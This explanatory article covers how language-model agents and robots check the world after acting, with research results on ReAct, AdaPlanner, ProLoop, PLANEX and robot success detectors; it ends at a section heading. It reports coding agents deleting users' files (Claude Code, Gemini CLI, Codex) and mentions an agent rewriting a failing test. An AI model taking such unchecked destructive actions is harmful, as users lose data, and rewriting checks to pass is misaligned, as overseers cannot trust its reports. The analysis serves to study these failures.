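# Do AI agents check the world after they act? State verification in robots and software agents built on language models

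## What is a closed loop, and what can an agent know about the world it acts on?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps by acting on something outside itself, such as the files on a computer, an online shop, or a kitchen with a robot arm. Many current agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. After each step, such an agent can check whether the step had its intended effect, which is called *state verification*, or it can assume so and continue.

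An *action* is anything the agent does to its environment, such as running a command, clicking a button or closing a gripper. The *state* is the set of facts about the environment that matter to the task, whether or not the agent can see them. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment, such as a command's printed reply, a screenshot or a camera image. An observation can easily fail to match the state. For example, a folder may hold forty files while the agent receives a listing of only the first twenty.

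### Open and closed loops

A toaster on a timer heats for two minutes and stops, whether the bread is fresh, frozen or missing, because nothing in it measures the toast. Engineers call this *open-loop* control, meaning that the result has no influence on what the controller does. A thermostat works in a *closed loop*. It measures the room's temperature, compares the reading with the setting, and switches the heating on or off, so the result of each action affects the next. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer.

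Open loops are often the sensible choice. They need fewer parts and work well when an action nearly always has the same effect, so a toaster, for example, doesn't need a camera. But an open loop cannot correct errors, whether its own or from outside. Even a closed loop corrects only what its sensor measures, so a thermostat in a warm hallway will leave the bedroom cold.

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to agents built on language models. It defines an open-loop agent as one that writes its whole plan from the task description and the first observation, then follows that plan whatever happens. A closed-loop agent also uses later observations. Some closed-loop agents keep the original plan and adjust only the next action, so they can choose reasonably at every step and still fail because the plan was wrong from the start. Others rewrite the rest of the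 plan when an observation requires it.

### State, observation and belief

Nearly every environment in which an AI agent works is *partially observable*, meaning that the agent cannot observe the whole state of the environment at once. A robot cannot see behind a cupboard door, and another program may have changed a file since a software agent read it. The agent therefore acts on a *belief*, an estimate of the state that it builds from its past actions and observations, much as a card player relies on the cards in hand and a memory of earlier play.

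A belief can be wrong even when every observation behind it was accurate. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. One test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders at a casual glance but point to another place on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. The agent cleared out the test environment in a way that was safe only for ordinary folders, so it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on one user's post, which has since been deleted.

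The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. The belief *b* gives every possible state *s* a probability. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the world's probable current state from its probable previous state. In the sum, *T* is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s′*. The factor *O* is the probability of receiving this observation if *s′* is the true state, and it corrects the prediction. An agent that acts without looking computes the prediction but never corrects it.

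A hypothetical example shows how much an observation can correct a prediction. Suppose a command to create a folder works 95% of the time. Prediction alone then leaves the agent 95% confident that the folder exists. If the agent lists the surrounding directory and the folder is missing, its confidence should fall to about 16%, assuming the listing is wrong 1% of the time. Even at 95% per step, the chance that all the steps in a chain of twenty worked is only about 36% if failures are independent.

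Language models keep no explicit table of probabilities. Their belief, if the word fits, is implicit in the text they have processed and appears in what they write next. It can therefore be hard for an outside observer to tell when the belief no longer matches the facts.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot create a folder. The software around it, known as the *harness*, supplies that ability by repeating a short cycle:

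1. The harness gives the model a text that contains the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is the name of a tool together with its inputs. In a robot, the model may instead name a skill such as "pick up the sponge", which a separate controller turns into movements.
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the text, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

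The model receives information about the effects of its actions only in the fourth step. If the harness cuts a long reply short or leaves out an error code, the model writes its next action without that information.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early and influential version of the cycle. At step *t*, the model chooses its next action from the context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), the full sequence of observations and actions so far. The model can also write "thoughts" between actions. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation; it only adds text to the context, such as a note on which part of the task comes next. The experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model that later ones have long since surpassed. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34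 percentage points on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online store.

It is doubtful that the thoughts were responsible for the performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found that even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. This criticism applies to the thoughts and the prompts, not to the underlying cycle of action and observation, which agents still use.

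### Receiving an observation and checking it

In the basic language-model cycle, an observation comes back before the next action, so the loop looks closed, but nothing forces the model to compare that observation with what the action was supposed to achieve. The result of the action is simply more text. A thermostat, by contrast, compares its reading with its setting because its builders wired it to do so. A language-model agent can receive observations throughout a task without checking any of them.

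Yao and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld of an agent that did not generate thoughts. Its context showed that a certain sink did not contain a pepper shaker, but the agent kept issuing actions that made no sense given that fact.

The same team also read 200 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Half of the runs came from ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, and half from a method in which the model reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without searches and none of the failures with them. Reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, made up 47% of ReAct's failures but only 16% of the other method's. The sample is small and the model is old, but it makes sense that access to outside evidence would keep the model from inventing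 facts without preventing it from misusing the evidence.

One remedy is to build the comparison into the procedure. Sun and colleagues designed a system in which the model writes its plan as a short program and ends each sub-goal with an assertion, a line of code that tests a postcondition (a statement that must be true if the step has worked). If the task is to put clean lettuce on the dining table and the plan has the agent wash the lettuce before it has walked to a sink, the washing fails and so does the assertion. The program then reports where the agent is, what it is holding and what its last three interactions were. The model uses this report to rewrite the plan, adding the walk to the sink, and resumes partway through. The comparison therefore takes place even if the model would not have made it unprompted. However, the model also writes the assertions, so any condition it leaves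 out goes untested.

Checking also requires a new observation. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a 2026 experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The standard agent reviewed its work by rereading its solution without running it, so it made no new observation of what the code did. LangChain changed the harness so that the agent had to complete a verification pass before it could declare itself done, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5 with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The new harness also gave the agent a map of its environment and detected repeated commands, so only part of the gain can be credited to the verification pass. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

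### The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

Gemini CLI is Google's agent for the command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, wrote in a bug report on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that it had destroyed a set of files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) both summarize Gupta's own account.

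Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent began moving files as if the new folder existed. According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination does not exist. The first file therefore took the name meant for the folder, and each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. When Gupta could not find the folder and asked the agent to undo its work, the agent tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

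The agent's moves were reasonable given its belief that the folder existed. Its one error was not checking that `mkdir` had worked. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta attributed the loss to the lack of a "read-after-write" check. Listing the parent directory after `mkdir` would have shown that the folder was missing.

It is less certain that the files were overwritten. In a note in frontpage's copy of the Hacker News discussion, Gupta professed "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and said AI had helped write the analysis. One commenter objected that `move` refuses to put several files under one file name. Another pointed out that the surviving file should have shown up in the recorded output, but did not. Microsoft's documentation for `move` does not describe the renaming. According to that documentation, the command prompts for confirmation before overwriting unless it runs from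 a batch script. Microsoft says that with `Move-Item`, a similar command in the newer PowerShell, the first file takes the missing folder's name and then an error appears. It remains unclear how the files disappeared, but either way, there was no check after `mkdir`.

It is also unclear why the agent carried on after `mkdir` failed. In its apology, the agent suggested that the command had "likely failed silently", but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence. The model may have misread an error message, or the harness may never have passed one on. A commenter in the same discussion described coding tools that did not tell the model whether a terminal command had failed. In either case, listing the parent directory would have exposed the problem.

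Losses of this kind have continued with newer models. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which would have confined it to a limited set of files. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Printing `HOME` just before the deletion would have shown which folder it pointed to.

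## What counts as verifying the state after an action?

An agent might list the parent directory after `mkdir` to check what the command did, or print `HOME` before a deletion to check whether it is safe to begin. Researchers call both checks "verification", along with several other activities, so the term needs a definition.

### The parts of a check

One task in Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, has an agent enter an invoice in a table. The postcondition is

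C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount]

where *S′* is the state after the action and *a* is the action with its inputs. *C* equals 1 if every bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. A full check of this action goes as follows:

1. The agent or its designer fixes the postcondition before anyone looks at the result.
2. After the action, a *verifier* gathers fresh evidence about the state, for instance by querying the table. The verifier can be a program, a second model or the agent itself.
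3. The verifier compares the evidence with the postcondition.
4. It returns a verdict of *true*, *false* or *unknown*.
5. The verdict determines what happens next: the agent continues, repairs the problem, stops, or asks a person.

The order of the first two steps matters because an agent that looks first can fit its standard to whatever it finds. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, likewise requires an "independently specified" account of what should have happened. It describes Self-Grounded Verification, a method in which a model writes down what completion would look like without seeing the run, and only then judges the run.

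A verifier that can't return *unknown* has to return yes or no even when the camera image is blurred. A wrong yes lets the agent build on a step that failed, while a wrong no makes it repeat a step that worked, which is expensive if the step was a payment. If the verifier can return *unknown*, the agent can look again. This is safe only if the verifier reads the state without changing it, which Mansoor and colleagues require.

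The last step separates verification from record-keeping. Chen and colleagues say a verdict must arrive while it can still change the current run. They also recommend that a verifier report which condition failed and the evidence of the failure, and leave the diagnosis for later. If a robot puts a cup down outside the target area, the postcondition is false, but the cause could be a misidentified target, a bad plan or a slip of the gripper.

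### Activities that resemble state verification

The most common substitute for checking the state is reading the tool's acknowledgement. Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the response channel, which carries the tool's reply, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. Reading the reply would be enough if it always described the change accurately. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) uses "execution equals success" for an agent's mistaken assumption that a task is complete because a call to another program returned normally. The algorithm printed in Mansoor and colleagues' paper still partly relies on this assumption. It accepts a plain success reply and consults the verifier only when the reply is ambiguous, even though they warn that a service can report success after carrying out only part of a request.

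Checking a tool's reply more strictly doesn't necessarily help verify the state. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches preconditions and postconditions to tool calls. In its worked example, a weather service must return a temperature, a description of the conditions and the humidity. One reply lacks the humidity, so the system rejects it and tries another service. That is reasonable for a lookup, whose purpose is to obtain a reply. The same kind of check on a refund tool would establish only that the receipt had the right fields.

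An agent that only rereads its own reasoning or code, as the standard LangChain agent did, has not verified the state, because rereading gives it no new evidence about it.

Checks before an action do use fresh evidence, but they test preconditions. *StateMirror* (2026) treats a coding agent's proposed action *a* as a bundle of assumptions φ(a), for example that a certain file exists or a package is available. A probe ψ tests each assumption *p* in the current state *s*, and the false ones form the set

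H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

If the set is not empty, the action depends on something untrue. Checking preconditions overlaps with state verification, because one action's postcondition is often the next action's precondition. In the Gemini CLI case, checking before the first `move` that the destination folder existed would have exposed the failed `mkdir`. But such a check cannot cover the final action of a task, or any effect that the next action doesn't need.

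The term "verification" can mislead because it also covers checks made before an action. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and sort them by when verification happens. In 15, the system checks the full plan before anything runs. In 8, it checks each action just before that action runs, and "runtime verification" is the survey's name for this check. In 6, someone analyzes the complete record afterwards, and the other 9 have no defined moment. None of these categories is a check of the world after each action.

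A single test at the end of a task, with the task's goal as its postcondition, can satisfy most of the definition. But it does not show which step went wrong, and it may come after the damage. For example, a final inventory of Gupta's folder would have revealed that the files were gone, but too late to prevent their loss.

An outside evaluator's score does not affect the run. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses external programs to judge whether the agent achieved the goal, and these programs may inspect the state thoroughly even if the agent never checks anything. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks and found only three that explicitly evaluate whether the agent itself can judge success or failure. A high score on most of the others is therefore weak evidence that an agent verifies its actions.

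### Four hard cases

Reading a refund tool's reply does not count as verification, because the tool may return "OK" when no refund exists. The agent has to look up the refund in the payment records. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested cases in which a tool's reply could report success when the intended result was absent, or failure when it was present. Verification reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on a pooled measure over 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). Where an action had only partly worked and the reply overstated the result, the reduction was 0.52, though over just 27 pairs. The benefit depended on the model. A GPT model did not benefit because it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these false claims, but such caution alone does not establish whether the refund exists.

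If an agent saves a report and confirms that the file exists, it has verified the state, and its verdict is correct even if the file is empty. The problem is that the postcondition was too weak. Mansoor and colleagues give the same warning about their invoice table, where a test for the row alone would pass a row with the amount missing. A complete postcondition can be hard to write. Their second task is to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but the formula they print for it tests only the account's status and activation time, so it would pass even if the customer received two messages. As they acknowledge, no system can work out the postcondition from the tool call alone, so somebody who knows what the action is for has to supply it.

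A third agent updates a customer's address, reads the record straight away and sees the old address. Many online services keep several copies of their data and update them at slightly different times, so a new reading can show an old state. The right verdict is *unknown* until the service has had time to update its copies. The reading alone can't distinguish a late update from a failed one, so the verifier also needs the service's normal update time. A premature *false* leads to one redundant update for an address, but for a refund it could result in the customer being refunded twice.

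The hardest case is an agent that writes some code, writes a test for it and runs the test. This meets the definition, because running the code produces real evidence and the test sets an expectation in advance. But if the agent has wrongly assumed that prices include tax, the code and the test will share the mistake and the test will pass. Chen and colleagues warn that a verifier and an actor can make correlated errors when they share sensors, training data or an underlying model, even if they are separate components. Park proposes the rule that "the executor does not approve their own work" and assigns final approval to a person or a separate critic agent. Chen and colleagues' argument implies that a critic built on the same model would only partly solve the problem. A passing self-written test is good evidence that the code does what the agent intended, but much weaker evidence that it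 does what the user wanted. If the agent rewrites the test after seeing it fail, a pass is doubtful evidence even of what the agent intended, because the postcondition is no longer fixed in advance.

### Execution monitoring in early robot planning

The idea is much older than language models. According to *Shakey the Robot*, the research institute SRI worked from 1966 through 1972 on a mobile robot with a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings. The robot, Shakey, was a battery-powered vehicle that moved through rooms, pushed boxes with a bar and took television pictures.

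Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by its preconditions, the statements it would make false and the statements it would make true. Going through a door from room R1 to room R2, for example, required the robot to be in R1 and the door to connect the rooms. STRIPS then replaced the robot's old location in the model with the new one. A separate program called PLANEX supervised the execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that supervision was needed because actions might not accomplish what the planner intended, sensor data could be inaccurate, and mechanical tolerances introduced errors. Making a new plan after every step would have handled many of these problems, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, judged that it would take too many resources.

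PLANEX instead worked out what had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes called this set of statements a kernel. For a plan of *n* actions, the last kernel, K_{n+1}, contains the statements that prove the goal. The earlier ones follow by working backwards:

K_i = Pre(a_i) ∪ (K_{i+1} \ Add(a_i))

The kernel before action *i*, K_i, contains that action's preconditions, plus every condition in the next kernel that action *i* will not make true. Before each step, PLANEX searched backward from the goal kernel for the first kernel whose conditions all held. If that was the goal kernel, the task was done. If it was K_i, the robot performed action *i*. If no kernel held, STRIPS made a new plan.

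Fikes illustrates this with an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together. The robot's model has box B1 in the wrong place, lacks box B5 and marks a closed door as open. On its way to B1, the robot bumps into B5, backs off, takes a picture and adds the new box to the model. The conditions for going to B1 still hold, so PLANEX repeats the action. This time the robot arrives and touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects B1's position, which shows that B1 and B2 are already together, so PLANEX skips the push. The robot then finds that the door is closed. No kernel holds now, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors to fetch the last box, after which PLANEX resumes the original plan at its final step.

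PLANEX differs from the definition above because it tested the kernels against the robot's model, not directly against the world. The model received new evidence only when an action routine happened to sense something, so it kept listing the door as open until the robot reached it. PLANEX also checked what the remaining plan needed, not whether the last action had its intended effects. This let it take advantage of luck, as with the two boxes, but it could fail to detect that an intended effect was missing if no later step depended on that effect.

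### Design by contract

Fikes compared the kernels to the assertions that Robert Floyd had used to prove programs correct. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Bertrand Meyer, 1992) also drew on Floyd's work, and brought preconditions and postconditions into everyday programming through the Eiffel language. In Meyer's analogy, a client of a Paris courier must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. In software, the caller of a routine guarantees the precondition and the routine guarantees the postcondition.

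Some of these postconditions compare the state after a routine with the state before it. A routine that adds a child to a tree node must leave `child_count = old child_count + 1`, where `old` marks the value on entry. Agents often need to make the same kind of comparison. If yesterday's report is still in the folder, "the file exists" is true before the agent does anything, and only a comparison with the earlier state will show whether today's save worked.

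Eiffel could test contracts while a program ran, and Meyer insisted that functions used in these tests not change the state. After a failure, a routine could try another strategy, or it could restore a consistent state and report the failure to its caller. In rare cases, it could determine that the failure was a false alarm and continue. Meyer was scathing about a textbook square-root routine that, when given a negative number, printed a message and returned to its caller as if nothing had gone wrong.

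Meyer nevertheless saw run-time testing mainly as an aid to debugging. A broken contract meant the software had a bug. Eiffel tested only preconditions by default, and once developers trusted a library, they might stop monitoring its postconditions. That policy suits agents poorly. A command that worked yesterday can fail today because another program has locked a file or a network connection has dropped, even though nobody has introduced a bug. Park similarly adapts Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs in which {P} A {Q} means that if *P* holds before *A*, then *Q* holds once *A* has finished. Park argues that, for an agent, *Q* is established only when something confirms it after the action.

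### How much a verdict is worth

Verifiers make mistakes too, so a verdict should change the agent's confidence without settling the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of actions fail. The verifier catches 80% of the failures but also raises an alarm after 10% of the successful actions. To keep the arithmetic simple, it never returns *unknown*. Out of 1,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
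|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Action succeeded | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of failure after an alarm:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

Most alarms are therefore false, even though the verifier is usually right. An agent that repeated its action after every alarm would duplicate a successful action 95 times in 135. When there is no alarm, the probability of failure falls from 5% to 10/865, or about 1.2%. If failures are independent and the verifier raises no alarm in twenty steps, the chance that all of them worked is about 79%, compared with 36% without a verifier. But twenty steps without an alarm would be unusual, since the verifier would raise 2.7 alarms on average over that many steps.

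These figures depend heavily on how often the action fails. If a robot's grasp failed half the time, an alarm from the same verifier would be correct 89% of the time, and if there was no alarm, there would still be an 18% chance that the gripper was empty.

At the original 5% failure rate, it is sensible to check again after an alarm before repeating the action. If a second, equally accurate verifier also raises an alarm, the probability of failure rises from 30% to 77%, provided the two verifiers err independently. A second verifier that uses the same screenshot and model may repeat the first one's mistake.

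## How do robots guided by language models check each step, and how well can they see a failure?

A robot's gripper can miss a cup without triggering an error, because the arm and fingers still moved as commanded. Checking whether the robot is holding the cup therefore requires observing the cup itself. Robots guided by language models usually do this with a camera and a second model, which turns the image into a judgment of success or failure, or a description that the planner can use.

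### Feeding results back to the planner

Early language-model planners for robots wrote out a series of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and assumed that each one would work. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, instead added text to the planner's prompt as the robot worked. The text came from three kinds of source:

- A *success detector* is a verifier that judges, usually from images, whether a physical action succeeded. It told the planner whether the last skill had worked.
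- A scene description listed the objects in view, or the parts of the task that the robot had achieved so far.
- A person answered questions that the planner asked about the scene or the user's wishes.

The planner needed no extra training. It read the new text and chose the next skill, which could be the same one again.

The team tried this on a real robot arm with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as the planner. The arm had to finish a stack of three blocks, or sort food and condiments onto separate plates, while the team added random errors of up to 8 millimetres to its movements. A version that looked at the table only once, at the start, succeeded 20% of the time. An updated list of objects alone raised this to 45%, success reports alone to 40%, and the two together to 90%. The team ran each task only ten times, but the gap is large. The feedback helped because the updated list included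 blocks that had been out of sight at the start, and the success reports prompted the planner to retry failed picks.

A robot sometimes needs to know more than whether its last action worked. In a simulated version with eight tasks, success reports slightly lowered the score on two of them. A running account of which sub-goals currently held did better than success reports on all eight, for instance 26% against 10% at stacking all the blocks. A robot can place a block correctly and later knock over the tower, and a report on the latest action alone may not mention the earlier blocks. PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey, avoided this problem by checking everything the rest of the plan needed.

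The largest test on real robots ran a mobile robot 120 times in an office kitchen, with Google's PaLM as the planner. The baseline, which received no reports on whether its skills had succeeded, completed 30.8% of the tasks. Success reports from a trained image classifier raised this to 48.7%, and adding descriptions of the objects present raised it to 60.4%. Most of the benefit came in runs where people deliberately made a skill fail. In drawer tasks with this interference, the baseline completed none, while the version with success reports completed 44.4%. A person supplied the object descriptions, so the 60.4% partly reflects human eyesight. Newer models have since surpassed both planners.

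Errors by the success detector caused some of the remaining failures. In other cases, the feedback was correct, but the planner ignored it and chose skills for objects that were not there.

### Changing the next action or revising the plan

Once a robot knows that a step has failed, it can adjust its next action or rewrite the rest of its plan. Sun and colleagues call a system that only adjusts the next action an *implicit* closed loop. With P₀ as the original plan, its choice is:

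a′_t ~ π(· | g, c_t, P₀)

Here *g* is the goal and c_t is the record of actions and observations so far. An *explicit* closed loop uses the same record to write a new plan:

P_t ~ ρ(· | g, c_t, P_{t−1})

Suppose a robot plans to take a mug from the cupboard, fill it with coffee and bring it to the table. The cupboard is empty, but there is a used mug in the dishwasher. Taking that mug is a sensible next action, but the robot also needs to add a washing step to its plan, or it will pour coffee into a dirty mug.

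Sun and colleagues class both ReAct and Inner Monologue as implicit, which is debatable. Inner Monologue's planner chose each skill based on the whole record so far, and when a person hinted that a purple block was too heavy to lift, it proposed finding a lighter one. That looks much like revising a plan, even though the planner never wrote one down.

AdaPlanner checks an assertion at the end of each sub-goal and rewrites its plan if the assertion fails. While the assertions hold, it keeps the plan and calls the model only for details such as which lettuce the agent found. On 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game, AdaPlanner succeeded 91.8% of the time with GPT-3, compared with 61.9% for ReAct. With GPT-3.5 the figures were 80.6% and 47.8%. But when AdaPlanner wrote its plans in ordinary language instead of code, its GPT-3.5 score fell to 46%, about the same as ReAct's, so revising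 the plan was not enough to produce the gain. Sun and colleagues say code helps because it leaves the model less room to invent things.

### Comparing the world with the goal, one condition at a time

AdaPlanner can miss an error in the middle of a sub-goal until it reaches the next assertion. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ProLoop*, describe a system that checks after every action:

1. A language model writes a single sub-goal, such as "heat the mug".
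2. A further model call turns the sub-goal into a list of desired conditions. Each names a type of fact, an object and a value, for instance that the mug's temperature is "heated".
3. After each action, the system updates a record of the current state in the same format. In a text game, a simple program reads the game's replies. On a real robot, a model that can read images describes what the camera sees.
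4. A small trained network compares every desired condition with the record and labels it *supported*, *unresolved* or *contradicted*.

The labels then determine the status of the sub-goal:

- *deviated*, if the last action was invalid or any condition is contradicted;
- *completed*, if the action was valid and every condition is supported;
- *ongoing*, in all other cases.

If the record does not yet contain the mug's temperature, the condition is unresolved and the robot carries on. If the record lists the mug as cooled, the condition is contradicted, and the system adds a description of the conflict to the prompt so that the model can correct course. The planner writes the next sub-goal only when the current one is complete. The three labels correspond to *true*, *unknown* and *false*, and the middle one keeps the system from treating unfinished work as failed.

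Zou and colleagues compared the methods on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 actions per task:

| Method | Success with Qwen3-14B | Success with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 83.6% | 87.1% |
| AdaPlanner | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| ProLoop | 96.5% | 97.5% |

ProLoop beat the best alternative in the study by 12.9 points with the small Qwen model and by 5.0 points with GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the lead may be even smaller with them.

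The small model's main weakness was judging when to move on to the next sub-goal. When it had to infer from the record whether a sub-goal was complete, it moved on too early in 16.1% of cases and too late in 11.9%. With ProLoop, it never moved on too early, and 98.7% of its transitions were on time.

Most of this gain came from the trained network rather than the written list of conditions. When Zou and colleagues had the language model compare the list with the state record instead, success fell to 86.6%, only slightly above the 85.1% the system reached with no explicit progress checks. The network learned from labelled examples in the same game, though, so it may do less well in a setting with other kinds of facts.

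ALFWorld also describes the results of actions in words, so the agent doesn't have to perceive them, which is the hardest part of a robot's job. Zou and colleagues ran 20 trials in which a real two-armed robot had to prepare breakfast or tidy a table, and 90% succeeded. They report no results for other methods on those tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the checks contributed. The record also keeps lasting facts until new evidence overturns them, which is how PLANEX came to list a closed door as open.

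### What a success detector receives and returns

Most recent success detectors are vision-language models, which take images along with text and write an answer. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, define the job as a yes-or-no question:

VLM(I_start, I_end, T, P_i) → B ∈ {0, 1}

Guardian receives images from before and after the action, the overall task and a description of the sub-task, such as "grasp the plate". With three cameras, that makes six images. It describes the images, compares them with the sub-task and then gives its verdict. This reasoning takes 4.3 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.68 seconds for a version trained to answer directly, but it raised average accuracy on executed actions from 80% to 83%.

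A pair of images leaves out whatever happened in between. The detector in Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, receives ten frames spread evenly over the attempt, plus the final frame from any other camera. The prompt tells it to count a dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt as a failure. It writes no explanation. The software reads the scores *z* that the model gives to the words "true" and "false" as its next word, and converts them into a probability of success:

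p = exp((z_true + b_true)/T) / [exp((z_true + b_true)/T) + exp((z_false + b_false)/T)]

The constants *b* and *T* (here a temperature, not the task) are small corrections that Chen fitted on separate recordings to bring the probabilities closer to the actual success rate. An answer takes about a quarter of a second. When Chen gave the detector only final frames from labs and robots it had not trained on, its score for ranking successes above failures fell from 0.890 to 0.776, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

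A robot could treat a probability near one half as *unknown* and look again, but this works only if the probabilities are reliable. On a type of robot that RoboJev had trained on, the probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. On the unfamiliar labs and robots, the difference was about 15 points, and the detector often underestimated the chance of success.

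Some recordings do not show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot datasets, and that person could not tell for 65 of them.

### How accurate the detectors are

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that always answers "failure" is right 90% of the time if 90% of the attempts failed. Researchers therefore often use *balanced accuracy*, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

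balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised)

A detector that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, however many of the attempts failed.

Guardian correctly identified 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.5%. It caught 89% of the failures in which the gripper missed its target and 85% of those in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or condition. In one example, it detected that a pot had moved to the burner on the right, but not that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

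Pacaud and colleagues also had a person read 300 of Guardian's written explanations. Across three sets of recordings, 68% to 93% of the errors began with a wrong description of the images, so the model's mistakes were usually in perception rather than in reasoning.

The broadest test so far gives lower scores. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures had happened by themselves. In most of the others, people had staged the mistake or created it by altering a recording. The table gives the balanced accuracy of eight detectors, averaged over the sources, and their scores on one source that consists of precise assembly work:

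| Detector | Tuned to detect robot failures? | Average | Assembly |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | No | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | No | 69% | 54% |
| Guardian | Yes | 63% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B | Yes | 62% | 50% |
| ViFailback-8B | Yes | 59% | 50% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Yes | 51% | 50% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Yes | 50% | 49% |

Every tuned detector scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, which had 2 billion parameters. Google has since released Gemini 4, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the upper rows don't show what the best current models can do.

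Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detection is close to perfect when the outcome shows in how an object moved, and close to chance when it depends on physical contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks almost the same as one that is fully in. The assembly scores fit this explanation well. The claim about motion has weaker support, because the team did not label each attempt by the kind of evidence it required, and drew the distinction from an informal reading of errors, most of them Gemma's. The highest score on any source, Gemma's 95%, came from recordings of staged mistakes, and a third of those mistakes were bad grasps, which also involve contact. The team acknowledges that assembly may also be hard for other reasons, such as the small parts and the knowledge of the task board that a judge needs.

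The errors are also more often false reports of success than of failure. When the evidence was unclear, Gemma tended to look for proof of failure and report success if it found none. In one recording, the robot drops an apple while carrying it to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In one source, which consists of 30 failed kitchen runs, Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 of the failures and Gemma caught 22.

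Longer reasoning did not seem to help Gemma much, since its wrong answers came with longer explanations than its right ones. A majority vote of the three best detectors barely improved on the best one. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 77.3% to 79.7% when it first marked the part of the image that would settle the question and then judged only that part. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. In similar trials with Gemma as the judge, the best score on assembly was 65%. Several of the benchmark's sources include recordings of force or sound, which might reveal contact better than a camera does, but the benchmark uses only images and instructions.

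### Why tuned detectors look strong in one study and weak in another

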